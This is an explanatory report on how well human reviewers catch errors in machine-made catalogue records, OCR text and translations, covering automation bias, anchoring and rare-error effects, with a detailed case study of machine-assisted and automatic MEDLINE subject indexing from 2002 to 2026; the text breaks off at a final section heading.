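# How well people catch errors in machine-made catalogue records, scanned text and translations, and what this means for overseeing AI

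## How people check machine output and how their checking is measured

Libraries, archives and translation agencies have used software to produce first versions of their work for more than twenty years. A program suggests subject terms for a medical article, turns a photograph of a newspaper page into text, or translates a manual, and a person then checks and corrects the result. That person, called a "reviewer" here, may be an indexer, a cataloguer, a volunteer corrector or a post-editor. The software improved over those years, so these trades have a long record of what happens to human checking as machines get better. That record also matters for advanced AI systems, because many plans for keeping them under control rely on people checking their output.

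### The work

An indexer assigns an article terms from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list with one approved name for each concept. This lets a search for "heart attack" also find articles that only mention "myocardial infarction". A cataloguer does something similar for books and also fills in fields such as author, edition, date and classification number. Software can suggest a term that doesn't fit, pick one that is too broad, or leave out one that belongs. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to notice because nothing on the screen shows that a term is missing. Two trained indexers will also often choose somewhat different terms for the same article, and both choices can be correct.

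Optical character recognition (OCR) converts the image of a page into text that a computer can search. Smudged ink, old typefaces and narrow columns produce errors, such as "m" for "rn", or two columns run together. Reviewers, many of them volunteers, compare the text with the image. With scanned text there is usually a right answer, and many errors stand out because they aren't words. Errors that look plausible, such as 1868 for 1863, are more worrying.

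Post-editing means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. How much to correct depends on the task. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, asked Finnish translation students for "light" post-editing, which meant keeping as much of the machine's text as possible, getting the meaning and grammar right, and changing sentence structure only where the meaning was wrong or unclear. Polishing the style as well is a different task, so a researcher who counts errors has to know which one the post-editor was doing.

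### Catch rates and escaped errors

The catch rate is the share of errors in the machine output that the reviewer finds and corrects. An escaped error is a machine error that remains after review. An unneeded edit is a change to output that was already acceptable. Koponen and Salmi counted an edit as unneeded if it wasn't necessary to make the sentence comprehensible, grammatical or accurate, and they judged separately whether the new wording was correct.

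For a batch of items with at most one error each:

escaped errors = items × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

An invented library shows how the parts interact.

| Records | Share wrong | Catch rate | Errors before review | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 100 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 2% | 50% | 60 | 30 |

When the share of wrong records drops from 10% to 2%, the catalogue improves even though the reviewer catches a much smaller share of the errors. Even with no review, 1,000 records at 2% would contain only 20 errors, the same number that escaped before. But if the library then makes three times as many records and the reviewer catches half the errors, 30 escape. That is more than at the start, although each record is half as likely to be wrong (1% against 2%). To hold the total at 20, the reviewer would have to catch two errors in three. Whether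 the total or the share matters more depends on the harm. A library user mostly cares about the share, but the total matters more where one escaped error can do serious damage.

The formula gives a misspelt publisher the same weight as a wrong drug name. It also leaves out the errors that reviewers add. Koponen and Salmi cite a 2013 study by de Almeida in which post-editors left essential changes undone in 11% to 15% of cases and introduced new errors in about 5%. Finally, the formula assumes that the error rate and the catch rate are independent, which they probably aren't. If a better machine stops making the obvious errors and makes only the subtle ones, the catch rate falls even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

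Measuring a catch rate is hard because somebody has to know where all the errors are. An expert can check the batch again, though experts miss errors too, or a researcher can plant known errors in advance. The estimate is also less precise when there are few errors. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 errors in 1,000 records, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is about 71% to 87%. If the machine improves and the same number of records contains only 20 errors, of which the reviewer catches 10, the interval is about 27% to 73%. As the machine improves, it therefore takes more records to measure how well people check its output.

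### Why a reviewer might miss more

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a standard definition that covers two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, people overlook a problem because the machine did not detect it. In an error of commission, they follow a machine's wrong recommendation. A cataloguer would make the first kind by failing to notice a missing subject heading and the second by accepting a bad one.

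The clearest measurements come from breast cancer screening, because a biopsy or several years of follow-up can establish whether a patient had cancer. Subject headings have no comparable test. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In the 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers did somewhat better with AI, correctly clearing 39% of the healthy cases compared with 21% without it. Of these two kinds of AI error, only the missed cancers made the readers less accurate. Every reader worked without AI first, so the order may have affected the results, and the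 test set contained far more AI mistakes than a clinic would see.

Errors of commission can be just as large. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The researchers had made up the scores, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. The first ten scores were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

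Both experiments used machines that were often wrong. Checking a very accurate machine less can be a reasonable use of time, but people are then less likely to catch the errors it still makes. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* links automation bias to heavy mental workload and to a model that is consistently accurate. An employer who buys better software to get more done is likely to create both conditions.

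Anchoring is the pull of a suggestion on a reviewer's own judgement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) suggests that it can affect people who are paying attention. The paper reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled quotations from community conversations with themes from a fixed list, a task quite close to subject indexing. In the main part of the experiment, the quotations came from New York discussions about Covid-19 and vaccination. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023), either as text beside the quotation or already highlighted in the form. Five people labelled each quotation. Majorities of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them. The theme "basing decisions on data" was applied to 4 quotations without suggestions and to 19 when suggestions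 appeared as text. Workers who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension questions no more often than those who did not, so they had not simply stopped reading.

Tiring attention, the oldest explanation for missed errors, does not fit review work neatly. In the classic vigilance experiments, people watch for brief signals that vanish if nobody notices them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with screening, where a complex image stays in view until the expert moves on. A catalogue record also stays in view, but a tired reviewer may move on too soon.

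### Rare errors

A better machine makes fewer errors, but people can miss a larger share of errors simply because they are rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search pictures for target objects, a task somewhat like airport baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) reports a similar experiment, in which twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds in 1,400 displays of 3 to 18 objects. A tool appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays, depending on the block. Half the participants could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as tools became rarer, while those with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%.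 Without their corrections, the second group would have missed 8%, 19% and 27%, about as many as the first. So these people had often seen the tool and pressed "absent" anyway, out of habit and haste. If this fully explained why people miss rare targets, rarity would hardly matter for a cataloguer, who can reopen a record.

The lack of a chance to correct answers doesn't seem to fully explain why people miss rare items. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that, in later experiments, this chance made only a marginal difference when the search was difficult. Mitroff's own later work with Biggs, *The ultra-rare-item effect*, also suggests otherwise. It analysed search performance in a very large set of trials. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted only 27% of the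 forbidden items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, against 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. These frequencies are for individual kinds of item. Similarly, a cataloguer may see errors every day but almost never see a particular kind.

Fleck and Mitroff had doubted that haste explained misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image. But in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed a much larger share of cancers in a clinic, where cancers were rare, than in a laboratory, where they made up half the cases. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal caseload of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers made up only about 1% of cases. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory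 session. The practice missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while the six missed an average of 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. But one would expect people to try harder with what they believe are real patients, which makes the result more worrying.

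What changes in the person when targets become rare? Signal detection theory, the standard tool for such questions, separates how well people can tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before they say "target" (the criterion). With z as the function that turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

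For a reviewer, the hit rate is the catch rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the reviewer edits. In Fleck and Mitroff's study, people without the correction key found an average of 90% of the tools when tools were common, and raised false alarms on 0.70% of the displays without a tool. When tools were rare, they found 69% and raised false alarms on 0.06%. The formula gives a sensitivity of about 3.7 in both cases, while the criterion rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. By this measure, the searchers could still distinguish tools from other objects equally well when tools were rare, but were much less willing to report one.

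Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity shifted the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift is probably smaller, since the smaller studies reported more extreme results, a common sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Few reviewers get such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them, although Fleck and Mitroff found it without giving any feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen a category as its members become rare. A reviewer who did that would start changing text that was already correct. Catch rates should therefore be reported with a count of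 unneeded edits, because a reviewer can catch nearly every error by rewriting everything, and a low catch rate can reflect caution rather than an inability to spot errors.

### Why a reviewer might catch more

Experience should help people resist wrong machine advice. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, though still not well. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, wrong advice lowered the accuracy of residents early in their training but left that of advanced residents about the same. Both studies compare groups of people at one time, and the experience they consider is with mammograms, so they don't show whether someone gets better at catching a particular machine's errors by working with it.

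Experience with a program should help people catch its errors, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. A volunteer who knows that the OCR program confuses "c" with "e" can check those letters first. The translation researcher Yamada says post-editors need to learn the common types of machine error for professional work. But this knowledge may become outdated, because a new version of the software can remove old errors and introduce new ones. A long-serving reviewer could then be looking in the wrong places.

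### The reviewer, the machine and the workplace

A catch rate can change because of a change in the reviewer, the machine or the way the employer organises the work. In a real library, all three tend to change at once.

To find out whether reviewers themselves change over time, a researcher must test them on output from a single version of the software. The researcher saves a batch of that output, lists its errors and splits it into two halves of equal difficulty. The same people check one half now and the other a year later, under the same instructions and time limits, and half of them take the halves in the opposite order. A comparison group that spends the year without the machine shows how much of any change comes from working with it. A further test with the machine switched off measures unaided skill, which is how well a person does the task alone. Losing that skill through routine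 use of a machine is called deskilling. Comparing novices with veterans on a single afternoon is much cheaper, but the veterans are the ones who didn't quit or get fired, so they may have been better from the start.

To measure the effect of changing the software, researchers must keep the reviewers the same. They run the same articles or pages through the old and new software and assign the results to reviewers at random, without telling them which is which. A difference in catch rate then comes from the output, though it could reflect either fewer errors or different errors. To separate these explanations, researchers could place identical errors in batches where errors are common and in batches where they are rare, roughly as Evans and colleagues did with their 50 cancers.

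The organisation of work includes quotas, minutes per item, whether a second person looks, and whether reviewers see every record or only those the software marks as doubtful. Researchers can also randomly assign reviewers from one pool to different arrangements while keeping the machine output the same. Fleck and Mitroff give a small example. They kept the search and the rarity of the targets the same but allowed searchers to use an extra key, and the miss rate for the rarest tools was 10% with the key and 31% without it.

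Most institutions have much weaker evidence, a comparison of records from before and after the new software arrived. In between, the staff gained years of practice, some of them left, and a manager may have raised the quota. The comparison can therefore show whether more errors go uncaught than before, but not why.

### Agreement, edit counts and speed

Because a catch rate is expensive to measure, people often report something they already have in their logs.

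Agreement is how far two indexers, or an indexer and a machine, choose the same terms. Showing people the machine's suggestions can raise agreement, which researchers usually take as a sign of reliable work. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five people chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted those labels. GPT-4 also appeared to improve, although its suggestions were the same. Its F1 score, a measure of match from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the labels of unaided people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. These were crowdworkers on a subjective task, with a model now several generations old, and expert indexers might be influenced less. Even then, high agreement would not show that reviewers had caught errors, because a reviewer who accepts everything agrees with the machine perfectly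 and has a catch rate of zero.

The number of edits depends on the reviewer's habits as well as the machine's errors. Koponen and Salmi examined every change that five students made to a 385-word text and judged 34% of the edits unnecessary, although the instructions had asked for light editing. Changes of word order and deletions of pronouns were generally unneeded. This was a small pilot with students, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. A falling count is also ambiguous, because the log records only the corrections made and not the errors missed. In the invented library, corrections per 1,000 records drop from 80 to 10 when the machine improves. A reviewer who still caught 80% of errors would have made 16 corrections. Most of the drop therefore comes from the machine making fewer errors, but the last six are errors that the reviewer would have caught at the old rate.

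Speed is an unreliable measure of how well people check, whether they are fast or slow. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered 231 milliseconds faster in the lead-up to a miss than to a find, which makes haste look like the cause. But Schroeder's crowdworkers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions than without them (66 to 79 seconds per quotation against 54, partly because they had an extra question to answer), and they still moved heavily towards the machine's labels and felt more confident. Some reviewers are also fast because they know the software and go straight to the likely errors. In a log of seconds per record, their times look the same as those of a colleague who has stopped reading.

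## MEDLINE indexers working with machine suggestions, 2002 to 2014

The US National Library of Medicine has one of the longest records of people working alongside an indexing program. It runs MEDLINE, a database of articles from more than 5,000 biomedical journals, searched through the PubMed website. In 2002 the library began showing its indexers subject terms suggested by software, and it tracked how often the indexers looked at the suggestions. Fully automatic indexing came later, so until 2014 a person still decided the terms for every article. The figures compare one year with another, but nobody followed the same indexers throughout, and the staff, software and workload all changed over the period.

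### The indexer's job and the program's suggestions

An indexer went through the full text of an article and described it with terms from Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the library's controlled vocabulary. MeSH had 27,455 headings in 2015, arranged in a hierarchy. Indexers had to pick the most specific heading that fit, such as the one for type 2 diabetes rather than the general one for diabetes. They could narrow a heading with one of 83 subheadings. "Lung/abnormalities", for example, means that the article is more about malformations than about lungs in general. They marked the headings for an article's main points with an asterisk and added "check tags", which are very common headings for things like species, sex and age group. In 2007 the average article received about 12 headings. The National Library of Medicine's undated slide *MEDLINE indexing* gives a required rate of four articles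 an hour, which leaves 15 minutes to read an article, choose its headings and enter them.

The Medical Text Indexer (MTI) suggested headings from the title and abstract alone. *NLM Medical Text Indexer* (Aronson, Mork and colleagues, 2008) describes the two methods it combined. The first split the text into noun phrases, generated variants of each phrase (synonyms, abbreviations, other word endings), looked them up in a large collection of medical vocabularies, and converted each match to the nearest MeSH heading. The second found the MEDLINE articles with the most similar wording, giving rare words more weight, and took the headings that indexers had given them. MTI merged the results into one ranked list. It doubled the score of any heading found in the title and used rules to remove known mistakes, such as suggesting seals, the animals, when the text contained "sealed". The library later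 added machine learning for twelve common check tags.

Words with two meanings caused many of the wrong suggestions. For example, Aronson and colleagues note that MTI might suggest a heading for psychological inhibition when a phrase refers to a drug's "inhibition" of calcium. MTI could also take headings from similar articles for topics that the new article never discussed. It missed anything mentioned only in the full text. Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman (2017), in *12 years on*, describe an article that identifies its animals only as "rats" in the abstract. An indexer who read the methods section would also add "Male" and "Rats, Sprague-Dawley".

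In 2007, MTI offered about 20 suggestions per article. Indexers' finished records contained 74% of the top-ranked suggestions but only 20% of those ranked tenth, so most of the suggestions were surplus.

The suggestions appeared in a separate panel that indexers could open or ignore. This followed a poorly received trial of an earlier program. Aronson, Marcetich and Port (1997), in *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MetaMap*, had six experienced indexers work on 54 articles with the suggestions already filled in. The indexers said it was like revising the work of a poor novice, and many tried to correct the list instead of taking only what was useful. The program suggested "Gonorrhea" for three articles that didn't mention it, because its dictionary listed "dose" as a synonym. One indexer worried more that nearly correct headings were "a potential disaster for an indexer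 going very quickly".

### Twelve years of use

Indexers consulted MTI's suggestions for 15.75% of the articles they indexed in 2002 and for 62.44% in 2014, according to Mork and colleagues. Daily requests grew faster than that share, from about 300 to about 3,000, because the number of articles also rose.

These figures measure whether indexers consulted the suggestions, so an indexer who opened the panel and rejected every heading counts the same as one who accepted them all. Even a click on a heading doesn't show that the suggestion influenced the choice, since many indexers clicked on headings they had already decided to use, to save typing.

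The library judged the suggestions by comparing them with the indexers' finished records. Precision is the share of suggestions that appear in the finished record, and recall is the share of the record's headings that the program suggested. Precision rose from 0.30 in 2007, when the library began tracking it, to 0.60 in 2014. Recall rose only from 0.52 to 0.56.

For an article with 12 headings, the 2007 figures imply about 20 suggestions, of which 6 matched the indexer's choices and 14 did not. The 2014 figures imply about 11 suggestions, with nearly 7 matches and 4 or 5 surplus headings. So indexers had far fewer surplus suggestions to reject, but they still had to come up with more than 5 of the 12 headings themselves, almost as many as before, and omissions are easy to overlook.

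Much of the rise in precision came from shortening the list of suggested headings. Krithara, Mork and colleagues (2023), in *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature*, explain that the library at first offered indexers long lists to pick from. Around 2010 it learned that this was slowing them down. When an unexpected heading appeared, an indexer couldn't tell whether the suggestion was bad or they had missed something, so they went back to the article. The library made the program suggest fewer headings, and precision rose from 30% to 50% almost at once. The change saved time, but it also removed a reason to reread the article. We don't know whether the rereading had caught any real omissions.

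### Hooper's measure of agreement

Precision and recall treat the indexer's record as the correct answer. Hooper's measure treats both lists alike, so it can also compare two people:

agreement = shared terms ÷ (shared terms + terms only in the first list + terms only in the second)

Suppose an indexer and the program share 6 terms, 4 more appear only in the indexer's list and 6 more appear only in the program's. Agreement by Hooper's measure is then 6/16, or 37.5%, although the program found 6 of the indexer's 10 terms. Near misses, such as "Diabetes Mellitus" and the heading for type 2 diabetes, count as complete disagreements. MTI's precision and recall convert to agreement of about 24% in 2007 and 41% in 2014.

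*Indexing consistency in MEDLINE* (Funk and Reid, 1983) is the largest of the older studies of how well two trained people agree. It compared the headings of 760 articles in the database that each had two sets. Indexers agreed more on an article's central concepts than on its minor points. The table uses figures collected in *12 years on*.

| Terms compared | Two indexers, 1968–1981 | Two indexers, 1983 | Indexer and MTI, 2014 | Person and MTI, first-line journals, 2014 |
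|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check tags | – | 75% | 62% | 71% |
| Geographic headings | – | 57% | 42% | 57% |
| Other main headings | – | 48% | 35% | 49% |
| All headings except check tags | 39% by hand, 43% by computer (1981) | – | 35% | 49% |
| All headings | 46% (1968), 48% (1975) | 55% | 41% | 54% |
| Articles | 16 (1968), 100 (1975), 50 (1981) | 760 | 673,125 | 27,068 |

Mork and colleagues call MTI's agreement with indexers comparable to agreement between indexers. This is generous for MTI as a whole, which was 14 points below the 1983 figure for all headings and 5 to 7 points below the two older ones. The studies of human indexers are also small and decades older, and MeSH has grown since. The title of the 1981 study, by Marcetich and Schuyler, refers to an aid for promoting consistency, so "by computer" probably means that indexers were using that aid. If so, software may already have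 been making indexers' choices slightly more alike 20 years before MTI, though a sample of 50 articles is weak evidence.

MTI matched the human level only in the last column, which covers journals with "first-line" indexing. From 2011 the library used MTI to produce the first version of the record for 14 journals where it did particularly well. A person then removed wrong headings and added missing ones, and the result went through the normal review. Krithara and colleagues say that the library treated MTI's output like a novice's work that a more experienced indexer revises. This is close to the arrangement that the indexers had disliked in 1997. Mork and colleagues counted 230 first-line journals in 2014. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, a literature review by Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), gives only 51 for 2015, and the reason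 for the difference is unclear.

For these journals the person started from MTI's list, so the 54% is closer to a measure of how much they left unchanged than a comparison of two independent opinions. Someone who changed nothing would have scored 100%, so the figure suggests that people edited quite heavily. If MTI's list and the finished record each had 12 headings, 54% agreement would mean that the person kept about 8, removed 3 or 4 and added as many. But the figure cannot show whether people removed the right headings, or how many of the headings they kept were wrong.

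### Did the program improve, or did indexers follow it?

Agreement between indexers and MTI could have risen because the suggestions got better, or because indexers looked at them more often and anchoring drew them towards MTI's choices. In the second case, MTI would have been scored partly against indexing it had influenced.

Mork and colleagues say their evaluation is unbiased because they left out first-line articles and because indexers used the suggestions for all other articles at their own discretion. Leaving out first-line articles removes the most obvious circularity. (The 2014 agreement figure for MTI includes them, but they are only 4% of the articles, and dropping them would lower the 41% by about half a point.) The second reason is much weaker. The crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment were also free to ignore GPT-4's labels, and their choices still moved a long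 way towards those labels. Neither reason changes the fact that many indexers had seen MTI's list before they finished the record.

The 2007 data allow a rough check on how much of the improvement came from shortening the list. Aronson and colleagues report the number of matches at each rank, so we can calculate how MTI would have scored that year if the library had shown only its check tags and ten best headings. That list would have been as long as the 2014 list, relative to the number of headings indexers used.

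| List | Suggestions per heading used by indexers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, as shown | 1.70 | 30% | 51% |
| 2007, check tags and top ten only | 0.94 | 43% | 40% |
| 2014, as shown | 0.94 | 60% | 56% |

Recall for 2007 is slightly lower here than in Mork's figures because the two sources' totals differ. Shortening the list accounts for 13 of the 30 points gained in precision. By itself, it would have cut recall by 11 points, but recall rose. At the same length, the 2014 list matched indexers' choices better than the 2007 list, by 17 points of precision and 16 of recall. This improvement could come from better suggestions, from indexers anchoring on the suggestions, or from both.

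Some evidence against heavy anchoring comes from BioASQ, an annual contest in which research teams' programs predict the headings of new articles. Teams had to submit their predictions within 24 hours, before indexers had processed the articles, so they couldn't copy the indexers. Mork and colleagues treat the contest as an unbiased outside test, but indexers could still look at MTI's suggestions, which if anything gave MTI an advantage. MTI still lost most rounds. In 2013 a program based purely on machine learning usually did slightly better, and in the last part of the 2014 contest the winner had an F1 score of 0.63 against MTI's 0.59. If indexers had mostly been copying MTI, its suggestions should have matched their records better than the rival programs' suggestions, which they had never seen. This doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because the rival programs learned from earlier MEDLINE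 records, which MTI may already have influenced, and at least one team used MTI's suggestions as an input.

The National Library of Medicine's *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MTI* (2002) provides more direct evidence, from a trial before MTI's launch. Ten volunteers, whose experience ranged from less than two years to more than twenty, indexed 272 articles with a list of about 25 suggestions available. They raised worries about misleading terms six times in their comments. One wrote, "I found myself considering terms that I ordinarily wouldn't have indexed."

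After each article, a questionnaire showed the volunteers the five highest-ranked suggestions that they had not used and asked why. Four of them then added one of these headings, for five articles in all. One volunteer had decided against a heading for the c-myc genes but added it after seeing it again, which may have been anchoring. Another added "Data Collection" after learning that MeSH uses it for surveys, so the suggestion seems to have corrected an omission. Both changes raise agreement with MTI by the same amount, and a log of headings would not show the difference between them.

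The evidence suggests that most of the rise in agreement came from shorter and better lists, and some from anchoring, which nobody has measured. The library could have estimated the effect of anchoring by comparing agreement on the 38% of articles for which indexers did not consult MTI in 2014 with agreement on the rest. Veterans were probably more likely to skip the suggestions, so hiding the suggestions for a random sample of articles would have been a better test. Mork and colleagues report neither comparison.

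### Who relied on the suggestions

The volunteers in 2002 rated, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed that the list was helpful. Their scores spanned the whole scale and averaged 5.4.

Five years later, Ruiz and Aronson surveyed the indexers for *User-centered Evaluation of the Medical Text Indexing (MTI) System*. Of the 48 who responded, 28 used MTI for at least half of their articles, and 20 used it less or not at all. The table leaves out neutral answers.

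| Statement | Regular users: agree / disagree | Others: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| I have confidence in the accuracy of the suggestions | 6 / 14 | 0 / 16 |
| Important subjects are sometimes missing | 20 / 3 | 16 / 0 |
| The suggestions encourage me to use extraneous terms | 12 / 8 | 7 / 6 |
| MTI makes me more productive | 17 / 3 | 0 / 14 |
| MTI has improved my skills as an indexer | 19 / 2 | 0 / 17 |

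The regular users relied on MTI without trusting it much, which is probably a healthy attitude for a reviewer. They mainly used it to save typing and to check for headings they had missed. But more of them agreed than disagreed that it pushed them towards extraneous terms, so they seem to have noticed some anchoring. Only 48 of the 127 indexers answered, and heavy users may have been overrepresented. The answers imply that respondents used MTI for at least 44% of their articles on average, compared with the library's estimate of about 30% for all indexing at the time.

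Less experienced indexers used the suggestions more, and others used them for subjects they knew less well. Library staff told Mork and colleagues that new indexers were learning the job faster, partly because MTI showed them headings they might not have known. Some experienced indexers rarely opened the list because they worked faster without it. Others, according to Giustini and colleagues, used it only to check that they hadn't missed a major topic.

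This is a sensible way to divide up the help, but it gives the suggestions to the people least able to judge them. Aronson and colleagues warned in 2008 that almost-correct suggestions might confuse junior indexers who lacked the training to tell them from correct ones. Some supervisors were evidently concerned too, since they told Ruiz and Aronson that they used MTI's list to check whether their indexers were relying on it too heavily. The supervisors' findings aren't reported. No one published a test of whether indexers who had learned the job with MTI could index as well without it, so the claim that it improved indexers' skills rests on their own impressions.

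The library paid its contract indexers by the article. Mork and colleagues argue that these indexers would have stopped consulting MTI if it hadn't been useful. Their continued use of it is good evidence that it saved them time, but not much evidence of accuracy, because someone paid by the article also has a reason to accept a plausible heading instead of going back to the text.

Indexers seem to have trusted MTI more by the end of the period. Mork and colleagues quote an indexer who said that colleagues had once found it unhelpful but most now saw it as "extremely helpful and overall very accurate". At that point, 40% of its suggestions still did not appear in the finished records.

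### Errors that nobody counted

This evidence doesn't give a catch rate, because the library did not publish, for any year, how many of MTI's wrong suggestions indexers rejected and how many they accepted. Precision doesn't show this either, because it counts as correct every suggestion that an indexer kept. When an indexer accepted a wrong heading, the error raised MTI's precision.

Rejected suggestions are a poor guide too, because counting them all as caught errors would greatly overstate the number of mistakes. In the 2002 trial, the National Library of Medicine collected details of 809 suggestions that the volunteers had rejected. The volunteers rated about a third as unrelated to the article and another third as closely related to it. Their most common complaint, made about 26% of the 809, was that the heading was too general.

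The library published little about the accuracy of human indexing either. *MeSH indexing based on automatically generated summaries* (2013) tested several programs on 1,413 articles but had no figure for how well human indexers agreed when indexing them. Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues wrote in *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (2026) that they knew of no publication reporting the library's internal accuracy or consistency.

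Such measurements are possible where the right answer is clear. Smalheiser and colleagues cite their own earlier analysis, which suggested that indexers working by hand missed about 3% of randomised controlled trials and that about 5% of the articles they labelled as trials were not. A similar check on obvious MTI mistakes, such as "Gonorrhea" for an article about drug doses, would have given at least a partial catch rate. The 2002 questionnaire came closest, but it covered only suggestions that the volunteers had turned down, so it missed any wrong ones they had accepted.

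## MEDLINE after indexing became automatic, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the National Library of Medicine began to let software index articles without an indexer, rather than only suggest headings. Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025), in *Filtering failure*, trace the change from a pilot with 8 journals that year to 40% of MEDLINE's journals in 2021 and all of them by April 2022. People the library now calls curators review about a third of the records afterwards, so an error can now remain because nobody reviewed the record, as well as because a curator missed it. Studies compare versions of the software, or groups of articles indexed in different ways. They don't track individual curators or measure the share of errors they catch.

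### Why the library automated

Articles were coming out faster than people could index them. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) reports that MEDLINE gained 734,052 indexed articles in 2013 and 1,279,327 in 2023. It also cites an estimate of about $10 an article for human indexing, which would come to nearly $13 million for the 2023 articles.

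In a webinar, the National Library of Medicine (2024) said that its backlog had peaked at over 850,000 articles and that new articles had typically waited one to three months for their headings. The library gives a longer average, 145 days, for articles that people indexed entirely by hand in fiscal year 2021. Software takes about a day. *Investigating the Impact of the NLM Automatic Indexer on Information Retrieval*, a conference talk based on 4,302 articles, generally supports the claim that automation shortened the wait.

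### Two automatic versions

The first fully automatic version, MTIA (Medical Text Indexer-Auto), relied mainly on a dictionary of headings, synonyms and trigger phrases, plus hundreds of handwritten rules. For example, the word "patients" triggered the heading "Humans", except in veterinary journals. The library tuned MTIA to avoid wrong headings, even if it missed some right ones. It assigned about 7 or 8 terms per article, while human indexers used to assign 10 to 15.

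In April 2024 the library replaced it with MTIX (Medical Text Indexer-NeXt Generation), which averages the predictions of three neural networks trained on millions of MEDLINE records from 2007 to 2022. MTIX estimates how likely each heading is to apply from an article's title, abstract, journal and year, so it can assign a heading for a topic that isn't named in the abstract. It assigns about 13 terms per article. Like the older suggestion program, neither version had access to the full text.

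The table shows how closely each version matched human indexing. Publication types are labels such as "clinical trial" or "systematic review".

| Measure | MTIA | MTIX |
|---|---|---|
| F1, all terms | 58% | 74% |
| F1, check tags | 62% | 87% |
| F1, publication types | 67% | 88% |
| Precision, all terms | 74% | 76% |
| Recall, all terms | 49% | 72% |

The F1 scores come from the NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024), the library's announcement of the new system, and are based on about 40,000 articles published between 2017 and 2022. The library gave the precision and recall figures in its webinar. Nearly all of the improvement is in recall. MTIX adds many headings that MTIA left out, and about the same share of its output as before matches the indexers' choices. Its weakest check tags are those for newborns, adolescents, young adults and people over 80, probably because abstracts often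 don't give ages in enough detail. The National Library of Medicine's *Supplemental Q&A from NLM Office Hours* (2024) reports that MTIX does better on organisms, chemicals, diseases and anatomy than on psychology, sociology, policy and research methods. In the weaker areas, it is more likely to omit a heading than to apply a wrong one.

Some mismatches with the human indexing are not errors, so the library also had indexers review them. With access to the full text, they compared MTIX's output with the original human indexing for 185 articles, which Sticco (2024), in *MEDLINE Indexing Update*, dates to 2022. They judged almost two-thirds of MTIX's extra terms to be as good as the original indexing or better, and only 12% to be truly wrong. The library puts the latter at 5% of MTIX's whole output, although its other figures imply closer to 3%. The results were worse for the terms MTIX left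 out, almost two-thirds of which were concepts it had missed entirely. After partial credit for near misses, precision rose from 72% to 92%, but recall only from 67% to 70%.

These figures imply roughly one truly wrong heading for every two articles. Where a human indexer used 12 headings, MTIX would miss two or three outright. Omissions are therefore several times as common as wrong headings, and reviewers find them harder to notice.

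The check probably makes MTIX look a little better than it is. The indexers were rating terms they had already been shown, so anchoring may have made them lenient. They also looked only at where MTIX and the original indexer differed, so they would not have seen a mistake that both had made. The library described this as an operational check and had no plans to publish it.

### The third that people still review

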